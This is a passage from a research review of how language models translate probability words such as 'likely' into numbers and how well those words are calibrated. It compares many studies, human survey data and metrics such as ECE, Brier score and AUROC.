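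They had spelled out the scale because some models, in early trials, gave higher numbers to less probable events. Asking for explanations made most models' answers more consistent, but it brought this mistake back in one model. With explanations, GPT-5.4 nano's answers for "impossible" ranged from near 0 to 90. In one explanation, GPT-oss-20b estimated the probability that anyone would type the exact text of the prompt, and so gave "almost certain" 1 percent.

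All these numbers come from asking models directly about a word. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* lists only 35.5 percent for GPT-4o's "very likely", but its researchers fitted that figure to how often the model's answers were correct, not to the number the model gives when asked what the phrase means.

### From a number to a word and back

A model may use "likely" for different probabilities when it writes the word in a reply than when it translates the word into a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* therefore tests whether the two uses match. The researchers gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 43 became "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" became 35, the error would be 8 points.

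Some error is unavoidable, because no model has a different phrase for every number. Suppose a model only ever returns k different numbers, evenly spaced. Each one covers a stretch of 100/k points, and a random starting number lies on average a quarter of that stretch from the middle. The smallest possible average error is therefore 25/k, which is 2.5 points for ten numbers. A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25 points.

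| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four small models did worse than if they had always answered 50. Only Mistral 7B was clearly no better than chance, though the paper describes a small subset of models this way. When the researchers randomly re-paired Mistral 7B's starting and final numbers, about one in ten shuffles did at least as well as the real pairing.

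A small error shows that a model uses probability words consistently, but it may still use them differently from people. For example, a model that called a 20 percent chance "likely" and then translated "likely" back into 20 percent would have no error.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, compared the probability words models choose with the ranges experts assign to those words. They gave nine models a list of 100 probability estimates for a single event, such as a catastrophic flood, and asked for the best of seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same term for the same estimates, and the true probability was on average 8 points from the midpoint of the experts' range for that term. For most of the other models, the distance was 24 to 41 points. Telling the models the central probability did not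 help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the word rather than in working out the probability from the list.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that current models cannot yet reliably describe probabilities in words. But six of the nine models they tested were small open ones, and GPT-5.4 did very well on this task. It did much worse at describing how firmly the estimates established the probability, with terms such as "somewhat certain". On that second task, all nine models mostly used moderate terms, whether the estimates were close together or far apart.

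All nine models also tended to choose terms that were too strong for the probability. This seems to contradict *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, which warns that readers will underestimate the probability a model is expressing because models attach higher numbers to the words than people do, but the two studies use different standards. If "likely" covers 66 to 100 percent, as on the IPCC scale, its midpoint is 83 percent. A model that calls a 70 percent chance "likely" then appears to exaggerate by 13 points, even though people usually take the word to mean about 70 percent.

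An earlier paper, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal's *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), tested how GPT-4 chose probability words based on raw data. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely it was that the next specimen's height would be below 99, with five choices from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, so "likely" and "maybe" are both defensible. GPT-4 beat random guessing on all four measures of consistency. Its best score, which was nearly perfect, was misleading because GPT-4 achieved it by choosing the same word even as the confidence level in the questions rose. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step clearly improved only one of the four scores.

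### Sentences, gender and language

In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues put 17 probability expressions in short sentences. A prompt gave a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked with what probability "you think" this will happen. They compared the models' answers with the full spread of answers in the University of Illinois survey. Sileo and Moens had used only the survey's medians, which are 70 percent for "likely", "probable" and "probably".

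GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points away from people's for "likely" and 10 points away for "probable" and "unlikely". The medians matched for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Part of the gap may come from the sentences given to the models, because the researchers wrote them and the people in the survey never saw them. A model's answer may depend on its prior expectations about the event described, such as how soon a rival will launch or whether a restaurant is the cheapest available, as well as on the probability word.

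The abstract also reports that models diverge from people when prompts contain gendered roles, but this does not show an effect of gender. Answers for sentences about "he" and "she" were almost the same, and no difference between them reached the usual threshold for significance. The gendered sentences described habits, such as taking the bus to work, while most of the neutral ones described events and places, so any difference in how models answered the two sets could be due to the topic.

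The language of the prompt mattered more. When Tang and colleagues translated the sentences into Chinese, the median for "highly likely" changed by 10 points in both GPT models. For "we doubt", it changed by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. A 65-point change is so large that the two versions can hardly have meant the same thing. A common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", so the translated sentence may have suggested that the event was probable.

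Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, which was trained mostly on Chinese text, gave significantly different numbers from people for 12 expressions. But the people had answered in English, and *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely* found lower average probabilities among Mandarin speakers. Without a group of Chinese speakers, we can't tell whether ERNIE's numbers also differ from those its users would give.

The journal *npj Complexity* has since published the study. In Fortune (2026), Kejriwal writes that a chatbot that says "likely" is "not assessing the odds the way we do". The comparison with people measured how models interpret the word in someone else's sentence, so it supports a narrower claim than Kejriwal's.

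The topic can also affect whether a model gives a number. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) studied how commercial chatbots interpret words for medical risks, such as "rare" and "common". According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, the chatbots were less likely to explain a probability when the medical problem was severe or the user sounded anxious.

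### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Asking what "you think" mixes up what the speaker meant by the word with whether the speaker is right. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by naming a speaker. Ninety-four people and ten models read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and gave the probability from the speaker's point of view. The sentences used 14 different expressions, and nobody could know whether the statements were true.

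The researchers scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same answer for that expression. GPT-4 matched 24.4 percent of people on average and Gemini 25.4 percent, while the average person matched 17.6 percent. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would have matched 27.6 percent. Typical answers score highest, so these scores show that GPT-4 and Gemini were close to the center of opinion. They don't show how much the answers varied, and the two models' answers varied much less than people's did. The two smallest models did poorly, with Gemma 2B matching 8.1 percent.

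This result does not necessarily contradict the study by Tang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 differed from people on 12 expressions, because the two studies measure different things. GPT-4 can be nearer to the average than most individuals are and still have a median that differs significantly from the group's. The prompts also differed, since Tang and colleagues asked for the model's own estimate.

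Belem and colleagues then replaced the pets with easy trivia. The speaker now believed it was likely, for example, that the capital of Peru is Lima, or that it is some other city. The answer should depend on the speaker's probability word and hardly on whether the statement is true. For the six models that had matched people best, however, the average number was 7 points lower when the statement was false, and the gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". A listener might reasonably assume that speakers tend to know easy facts, which could explain some gap, but the gap was much smaller for people than for the models.

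The effect also appeared with 400 statements from school science tests. Nine of the ten models gave significantly different numbers for true and false statements, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points. The effect remained when the researchers allowed some randomness in the answers instead of always taking the model's most probable one, with gaps of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

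The same tendency can affect a summary. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists considered a claim "probable", and asked for a headline for each. When the claim was that human activity is the main cause of climate change, the headline said scientists "conclude" it. When it was the false claim that early vaccination increases the risk of autism, the headline said a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline is arguably better for the public, but neither conveys how sure the scientists were.

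It is unclear whether newer models still do this, because all ten models tested date from 2024 or earlier and no repeat of the experiment on newer ones seems to be available. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested many newer models, but its prompts contained no statement that a model could treat as true or false.

### Probabilities without a word to translate

A model's own expectations may affect how it reads "likely". Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected such expectations directly in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They asked people and eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to read a situation such as a drought and rate the likelihood of a possible effect, such as crops dying, from 0 to 100. For each of the 210 items, 25 to 30 people gave ratings and each model answered 30 times.

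Models agreed well with people about effects that were very likely or very unlikely. They seldom gave ratings near the middle, although people often did. Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on every item. Telling models to reason longer did not significantly change their median ratings, and prompts that described different personalities did not make the answers vary as much as people's.

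Kamath and colleagues gave both people and models a guide that labeled 66 to 84 "likely" and 50 a "totally even chance", so these ratings do not show what models themselves mean by "likely". The ratings do suggest which probability words a model will have occasion to use. These models mostly avoided the part of the scale that includes diagnosis A, at 35 percent, and the leading outcome in many questions with several answers.

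### Do models treat the words as vague?

No study seems to have measured a language model's membership function for "likely" or any other probability word. The nearest substitute is *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023), in which Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues asked GPT-4 and groups of people what probability each of 23 phrases expresses. They then asked them to rate how imprecise each phrase is, from 0 to 100. Half of the people judged the phrases as investment advice and half as medical advice.

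GPT-4's probabilities matched people's more closely than the typical person's did, but were more spread out. Phrases 50 points apart for GPT-4 were only about 41 points apart for people. The difference was greater for ratings of imprecision, which varied between phrases only 53 to 71 percent as much for people as for GPT-4. Maloney and colleagues see this as GPT-4's failure to predict how people would use the scale, since imprecision has no standard unit.

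GPT-4 rated "low risk" at 85 percent as investment advice and 10 percent as medical advice, but neither number shows which outcome GPT-4 was rating. In the explanations reproduced in the journal version, *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (2024), it took a "low risk" investment to be one that would probably gain value, and a "low risk" of headache to mean that a headache was uncommon. The researchers treat the 85 percent answer as an outlier and a possible sign of instability, but GPT-4 had picked a different outcome from the one people had in mind.

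An imprecision rating cannot replace a membership function, because it does not show which probabilities a word covers. Two phrases with the same rating could be centered on 20 and 80 percent. Repeating a question does not produce a membership function either. A model that answers 70 percent for "likely" every time might still consider 60 percent almost as good, and a model whose answers vary may just be unreliable.

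Researchers could easily adapt the pair comparisons of Rapoport and colleagues to language models by replacing the two spinners with two written probabilities. Presenting each pair in both orders would be worthwhile, in case the model favors whichever probability comes first.

### One event at a time

Each of these studies tests a single event that either happens or doesn't. None shows the model how the remaining probability is divided among competing outcomes.

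| Study | What the model judges | How the design leaves out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* | An unnamed event | The prompt defines 50 as a coin flip |
| Cerda-Mardini and colleagues | One event, such as a flood | The list of terms includes "about as likely as not" |
| Kamath and colleagues | One possible effect of a situation | The guide labels 50 a "totally even chance" |
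| Tang and colleagues | One statement, or one range of values | The question is whether the statement is true or the value falls in the range |
| Belem and colleagues | One statement by a named speaker | The question is how likely the speaker thinks it is to be correct |
| Maloney and colleagues | A gain in value or a side effect | Each phrase describes one event |

The assumption is strongest where the prompt uses a coin toss to explain what 50 means. A coin has two sides, so a model that follows the definition has to weigh the event against its absence. Labeling only the ends of the scale would have been enough to show which direction meant more likely. In the other studies, the model could in principle consider competing outcomes, and some sentences encourage this. "The restaurant is likely the cheapest option available" implies a comparison with several other restaurants. But the studies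 did not vary the number of restaurants or the price of the strongest competitor, so their results cannot show whether the comparison affected the model's number.

Kamath and colleagues read 100 samples of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and 90 of them included other possible outcomes unprompted. In one sample about a cyclist with a flat tire, the model listed replacing the tube and going to a shop as alternatives to pumping up the tire. Such lists are not evidence that the model uses "likely" to mean "more probable than the others", because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and listing alternatives could simply be a way to estimate the event's own probability.

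*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* leaves phrases such as "more likely than" to future work because they can describe a rise from 10 to 15 percent or from 40 to 90 percent. Testing those phrases would be useful, but they state the comparison explicitly, unlike "likely" on its own.

Two of the studies started from material that could have been used to test this. Belem and colleagues took their trivia from multiple-choice questions and kept one option per statement. Kamath and colleagues began with pairs of possible effects and asked about each effect separately. Researchers could restore the other options to the trivia questions and state a probability for each. They could then keep the focal outcome at 35 percent while changing the probability of its strongest rival.

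## How often is a language model right when it says "likely"?

A model that always translates "likely" as 70 percent could still be right only 40 percent of the time when it calls its own answers "likely." To measure how often it is right, researchers have to check those answers against the correct ones. The percentage varies between models and between sets of questions. It may also depend on how many possible answers a question has, but researchers do not seem to have tested that separately.

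### From a word to a score

In a standard benchmark, a researcher asks a model questions with known answers and tells it to express its confidence in words. The researcher converts the probability word in each reply to a number, such as 70 percent for "likely", and compares that number with whether the answer was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the usual measures need only a confidence score and a verdict of correct or incorrect for each answer.

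One common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N)·|accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of the group that is correct, and confₘ is the group's average confidence. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the confidence and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower values are better for both measures.

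A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the scores are uninformative and 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that inflated all its scores equally would have the same AUROC.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards for nine major models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

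### One thousand "likely" answers

The chatbot in the first section looked overconfident because it called a diagnosis with a 35 percent probability "likely", and these measures quantify how overconfident it looked. Suppose a model answers 1,000 five-option questions, each time correctly estimating the options' probabilities at 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent and calling the most probable one "likely". About 350 of its answers will be right.

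If the researcher counts "likely" as 70 percent, the calibration error is 35 percentage points. The Brier score is 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by assigning 50 percent to every answer. The AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same label. The model is badly overconfident on the absolute reading, but all 1,000 labels are true on the comparative reading, including those on the 650 wrong answers, because each chosen option was more probable than any other.

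Marking each answer correct or incorrect reduces five possible answers to two outcomes, and the chosen option is not more likely than the other four combined. A researcher could test the comparative reading, in which "likely" means more likely than any other single option, by having the model rank all five. If its first choices were right about 350 times and its second choices about 250 times, that would confirm that the first choices were ahead.

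If the same model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which the leading answer always has a probability of 60 percent, it again calls every leading answer "likely", and about 600 are right. The calibration error drops to 10 points, although the model's probabilities were correct both times and it followed the same rule for using the word.

The standard score is still useful to someone who will act on the answers and needs to know that most of the first thousand are wrong.

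### Does a word keep its accuracy on new questions?

Researchers usually take the number for "likely" from studies of people. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) instead based the number on each model's own accuracy. They studied epistemic markers, which include probability words as well as phrases such as "fairly certain". For each marker, they calculated the share of answers containing it that were correct, then used that share as the confidence score whenever the marker appeared in answers to other questions.

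Across seven models, including GPT-4o, the average calibration error was 8.2 points when the new questions came from the same dataset. It was 17.7 points when they came from a different one, slightly worse than the 16.6 points when the models stated their confidence as a number. The order of the markers also varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the order never changed.

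Small samples make rare markers hard to judge. Liu and colleagues put the margin of error at about 23 points for a marker that appears 10 times, 10 points for 50 appearances, and 5 points for 200. But the order of the markers was no more stable when they kept only markers with at least 100 appearances, so small samples are not the main reason it is unstable.

Liu and colleagues conclude that markers are an unreliable guide to a model's confidence, but some of the instability could come from the number of options. Three of their seven datasets had yes-or-no questions, including a set of math problems converted to that form, and the other four were multiple choice. A model that called every leading answer "likely" would have a different accuracy on each kind, as in the example above. The datasets also differed in topic and difficulty, so the number of options may not be the cause. Researchers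 could test this by asking the same questions with two options and with five.

The number of options also matters for another of their criticisms. They expected models to have some markers with an accuracy near zero, but found markers with an accuracy below 10 percent in only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset. If a model's probabilities are accurate and it picks the most probable option, it should be right at least 20 percent of the time with five options and at least 50 percent with two. It would therefore have no reason to use a marker that means 5 percent for the answer it has chosen.

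### Learning a number for each phrase

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* also derives numbers from a model's record, but starts with the numbers people assign to phrases. It pools human ratings of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The researchers told models to use such phrases in their answers and list those they used. They then scored each answer by averaging the human values of its phrases.

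With the human values, the scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school math problems, where correct answers tended to receive lower scores than incorrect ones (AUROC 0.41).

The researchers' method, VOCAL, replaces the human values with values learned from the model's own answers. For a single answer, the loss to minimize is

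L = −z·log(c̄) − (1 − z)·log(1 − c̄)

Here z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and c̄ is the average value of the phrases in it. The loss is small when correct answers contain phrases with high values and incorrect answers contain phrases with low ones. VOCAL averages this loss over the training answers and adds a penalty:

γ·Σ wᵢⱼ(cᵢ − cⱼ)²

The penalty pulls the values cᵢ and cⱼ of two phrases together if the phrases are similar, so data on a common phrase can help set the value of a rare one. The weight wᵢⱼ measures similarity by how many three-item sequences, presumably of letters, the two phrases share. By this measure "likely" is closer to "unlikely", with which it shares four of six distinct sequences, than to "very likely", with which it shares four of nine. The paper calls this similarity semantic, but the penalty can pull together the values of phrases with opposite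 meanings. The effect is probably small, since γ is only 0.005.

VOCAL had the highest AUROC in five of six comparisons with methods that also need only one answer but use the probabilities the model assigned to its own text. For GPT-4o on science questions, VOCAL's AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.66 and 0.65 for the other methods. The phrases therefore contain information about which answers are right.

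The values for individual phrases are much less trustworthy:

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5, medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 | not listed |
| "most likely" | 0.850 | not listed | 1.000 |
| "highly likely" | not listed | not listed | 0.008 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.908 |

These values are fitted weights, and they would equal accuracy rates only if every answer contained one phrase and there were no penalty. If they were accuracy rates, GPT-3.5 would almost always be right when it wrote "likely" and almost always wrong when it wrote "highly likely". When an answer contains several phrases, only the average of their values affects the loss. For example, if "likely" and "confident" always appear together, in answers that are right 60 percent of the time, values of 0.6 and 0.6 fit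 as well as 0.2 and 1.

Values for rare phrases are also unstable. The researchers trained VOCAL on 300 questions from each dataset, so a phrase that appears in only one or two answers can get an extreme value by luck. They acknowledge this and added the penalty because of it. The GPT-4o list also gives "because" the same value as "very likely".

The GPT-4o values look rescaled, too. They are all multiples of 1/31, up to rounding, and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Stretching closely spaced values to fill the whole range would produce this pattern. If so, the 0.000 for "likely" means only that "likely" tied for the lowest value. The paper's title relies on the 0.355 for "very likely", which is weak evidence that GPT-4o uses the phrase when it is uncertain.

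### Does "most likely" come from the question?

Medical exam questions often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis, so a model that uses the phrase may just be repeating the question. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* reproduces a question from the medical dataset MedQA that asks for the "most likely underlying cause" of a man's stomach problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly replied that the condition was "most likely caused by" an autoimmune process, and it listed "most likely" among its expressions of uncertainty.

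The lists of phrases partly support this explanation. "Most likely" is on GPT-3.5's list for MedQA but on neither list for science questions. The MedQA list also contains "most appropriate", "most common" and "best course of action", which do not express a probability but would fit easily into an exam question. The extraction method would not catch phrases repeated from the question, because the models report their own phrases and the method, as described, does not compare them with the question.

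This is an inference, though. Diagnoses tend to be less certain than answers to school science questions, so models might write "most likely" more often about medicine however the question was worded. There seems to be no count of how many MedQA questions contain the phrase or how often answers repeat it. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) provides indirect evidence. It inserted 50 expressions of certainty or uncertainty into prompts and found that they strongly affected models' accuracy. It suggests that models may be imitating the way people use such expressions rather than reporting their own uncertainty. A direct test would be to change "What is the most likely cause?" to "What is the cause?" and see whether the phrase disappears from the answers.

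When a model repeats "most likely" from the exam question, the phrase may also mean only "more probable than the other options", as it does in the question. The 85 percent in the human table instead fits the meaning "very likely".

### Comparing a word with the model's own consistency

A model could use "likely" consistently for answers it is fairly sure of, even if many of those answers are wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this by comparing uncertainty markers such as "likely" with the model's internal confidence instead of with correctness. For each sentence, they had the model answer the same question 20 more times, and another model judged whether each new answer was consistent with the sentence. Internal confidence is the share of consistent answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. The marker internal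 confidence of "likely" is the average of these values over all sentences containing the word in a given dataset.

Liu and Cohan calculated this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They used seven measures to check whether the markers were stable and distinct:

| What the measure captures | Lowest and highest of the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a marker's value predicts confidence on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
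| The same error on questions from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| How much a marker's value varies between datasets, relative to its average | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| How much different markers' values vary within a dataset, relative to their average | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Agreement between datasets on the order of the markers (1 is perfect) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between markers' values and the model's accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
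| Correlation between markers' values and how well the model's wording, as people would read it, matches its internal confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Every model had a larger error on questions from a different dataset. The order of markers seems fairly stable for most models, partly because the researchers counted "no hedge at all" as a marker. When they excluded it, agreement on the order fell for 11 of the 13 models. For Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Much of the apparent stability therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, rather than from differences between words.

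The values for Qwen3-32B show how much a word's internal confidence can change:

| Word | SimpleQA | PopQA | AmbigNQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

SimpleQA contains difficult factual questions, and SciQ contains four-option science exam questions. Qwen3-32B was far more consistent when it said "possibly" on SciQ than when it said "likely" on SimpleQA. A user who did not know how hard the questions were would learn little from either word.

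This pattern could also arise if models use "likely" to mark their leading answer, since that answer can have a much lower probability on an open question than on one with four options. But a model that hedged out of habit would produce the same pattern, and Liu and Cohan found that markers' values tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on a dataset.

Their 20 extra answers could help to separate these explanations. Suppose 7 of the 20 agree with the model's original answer. The other 13 might all be the same rival answer or 13 different ones. Internal confidence is 0.35 in both cases, but the original answer is the most common one only in the second. Researchers could check whether models use "likely" more often in that case.

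### Treating a phrase as a range of probabilities

A score that counts "likely" as exactly 70 percent ignores how vague the word is. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a probability distribution over the numbers it might stand for. "Maybe", for example, could be a curve peaking at 50 percent and sloping down on both sides. Unlike a membership function, the curve must have an area of 1 under it, so it shows how often the phrase stands for each probability.

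An answer labeled "maybe" then counts partly toward several confidence groups instead of wholly toward one. If 20 percent of the curve for "maybe" lies between 40 and 50 percent, each "maybe" answer counts as a fifth of an answer in that group. The share of correct answers in group m becomes

accₘ = Σ wₙₘ·yₙ / Σ wₙₘ

where wₙₘ is the part of answer n's curve that falls in group m, and yₙ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

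This makes the score less sensitive to where the researcher draws the lines between groups, but it does not help with the comparative reading. In the example with 1,000 questions, a researcher could replace the fixed 70 percent with a curve around 70 percent that lies almost entirely above 35 percent. Every group would still have 35 percent correct answers, and the calibration error would still be about 35 points.

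Wang and colleagues first applied the method to radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital. Each pair had a chest X-ray report and a report on a more detailed CT scan, which served as the correct answer. The curves came from a survey of how radiologists understand the phrases. Radiologists tended to be overconfident with phrases such as "likely" and underconfident with phrases such as "possibly". The researchers note that this fits earlier work on how people perceive probabilities. Another possible reason is that a radiologist may write "likely pneumonia" to mean that pneumonia is the leading explanation, while the method scores each condition only as present or absent.

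They also tested language models on science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models gave their confidence either as a number or as one of 12 phrases. GPT-4o had proposed the phrases and their curves.

| Model | Science: number | Science: phrase | TruthfulQA: number | TruthfulQA: phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
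| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The figures are calibration errors. To calculate them, Wang and colleagues replaced each phrase with the average of its curve. Phrases had lower errors than numbers in all six comparisons. However, errors were higher when the phrases and curves came from a survey of people, so the low errors partly depend on using a model's own definitions. Users do not have those definitions and will interpret the phrases in their own way. All three models are several generations old.

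To improve calibration, the researchers calculate which phrases a speaker should replace. Under their method, a model might change 30 percent of its "likely" answers to "maybe". This can reduce overconfidence, but in the example with 1,000 questions, a user who read "maybe" would no longer learn that the chosen option was ahead of the other four.

### Fitting numbers without an answer key

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fit numbers to a model's probability words without checking its answers. For a decision such as whether to approve a loan, a language model first lists relevant yes-or-no factors, such as whether the applicant has a stable job. The model then rates how likely approval is for up to 256 combinations of these factors, using one of seven phrases for each, from "very unlikely" through "neutral" to "very likely".

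The system has to learn both how the factors affect the probability of approval and what number each phrase stands for. Knowing either would make the other easy to estimate, so He and colleagues use expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between the two. It starts with numbers for the phrases taken from psychological studies. For each combination of factors, it estimates the probability as a weighted average of the number for the model's phrase and the prediction of a formula based on the factors. If "likely" currently stands for 70 percent, the formula predicts 60 percent, and both have equal weight, the estimate is 65 percent. The algorithm then adjusts the formula and the phrases' numbers to fit these estimates better, keeping the phrases in order, and repeats until the results stop improving.

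Without this step, the system's average F1 score, which measures how accurate its decisions are, was 6.8 points lower, so the fitted numbers seem useful. But they are the values that make a model's judgments consistent with one another, and they don't measure how often the model is right when it says "likely".

The general formula in *IDEA* allows any number of outcomes, but the paper tests only decisions with two. Extending the method to more outcomes would also require revisiting its assumption that a higher probability never gets a weaker phrase. A model that used "likely" to compare an outcome with its alternatives would violate that assumption if it called the leading outcome "likely" at 35 percent in one decision and a trailing outcome "unlikely" at 40 percent in another.

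## Which reading do language models use when there are many answers?

As of December 6, 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether changing the probabilities of the other outcomes affects whether a language model calls a given outcome "likely". It is therefore unknown whether models use the absolute, comparative or typicality reading.

In the closest work, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had models choose a term such as "likely" to describe a known probability. None of their six scenarios included competing outcomes, even one about recommending restaurants, where there would naturally be several options. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks for the same forecast on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and as one of five percentage ranges. This is a good format for comparing words with numbers, but the forecast is whether one experimental condition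 has a higher average outcome than another, so there are only two possible answers.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) builds on Yalcin's work and tests which inferences with "probably" models accept. For example, "it will probably be cold and wet" should support "it will probably be cold". This kind of test could help separate the readings. If A, B and C are the only possibilities and A is more probable than either of the others, "A is likely" follows on the comparative reading but not on the absolute one. However, the paper's example inferences test logical form, not the effect of a more or less probable alternative.

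### Listing several answers with probabilities

Researchers know more about how models assign numerical probabilities when there are many possible outcomes. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared three prompts. The first asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. The second, called top-k, asked for the k best guesses and a probability for each, with k set to 2. The third asked for a verbalized distribution, which is a list of possible answers whose probabilities add up to 1. For open-ended questions, the list had to include "None of the above", because a model can't name every possible answer.

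In all three cases, the researchers took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice and checked whether its probability matched how often such answers were right. These are the calibration errors, where lower is better:

| Model | Multiple choice: one answer | Multiple choice: two guesses | Multiple choice: distribution | Open-ended: one answer | Open-ended: two guesses | Open-ended: distribution |
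|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

Distributions had the lowest error in all eight comparisons, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. But these are averages over several datasets, and distributions did worse on some easy questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4.1's error was 0.073 with a distribution and 0.053 with a single answer. It got 94 percent of these questions right with a distribution. Overconfidence alone could therefore produce an error of at most 0.06, so some of its answers must have been underconfident.

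GPT-4.1's error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223 when Wang and colleagues stopped requiring its probabilities to add up to 1. When they then divided each probability by the total, the error fell to 0.109. Part of the requirement's benefit may therefore be arithmetic, since dividing by a total above 1 lowers every probability, which helps an overconfident model. On open-ended questions, though, dividing by the total made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

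Qwen3-4B also did worse on math when asked for a distribution of answers. Its accuracy on competition problems fell from 73 to 67 percent, and its calibration error rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because a calculation leads to one result, which leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Additional training largely solved the problem.

These scores concern only the top answer, while the comparative reading also depends on the rivals. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers scored the whole distribution with a version of the Brier score:

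Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. A model that gives n options equal probabilities always scores 1 − 1/n, which is below 1. Qwen3-4B scored 0.387 on MedQA but 1.190 on a harder set of medical questions, so it would have done better on the harder set by giving every option the same probability.

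Language models' probabilities for a set of answers often don't add up to 1 unless something forces them to. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a model called Jev that was asked separately how probable each of three labels was, when exactly one applied. The three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. People made a similar mistake with the sea-level ranges in an earlier section. The probabilities of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, added up to only 0.71 on average, although the researchers read these from the first word of its answers instead of asking for a number.

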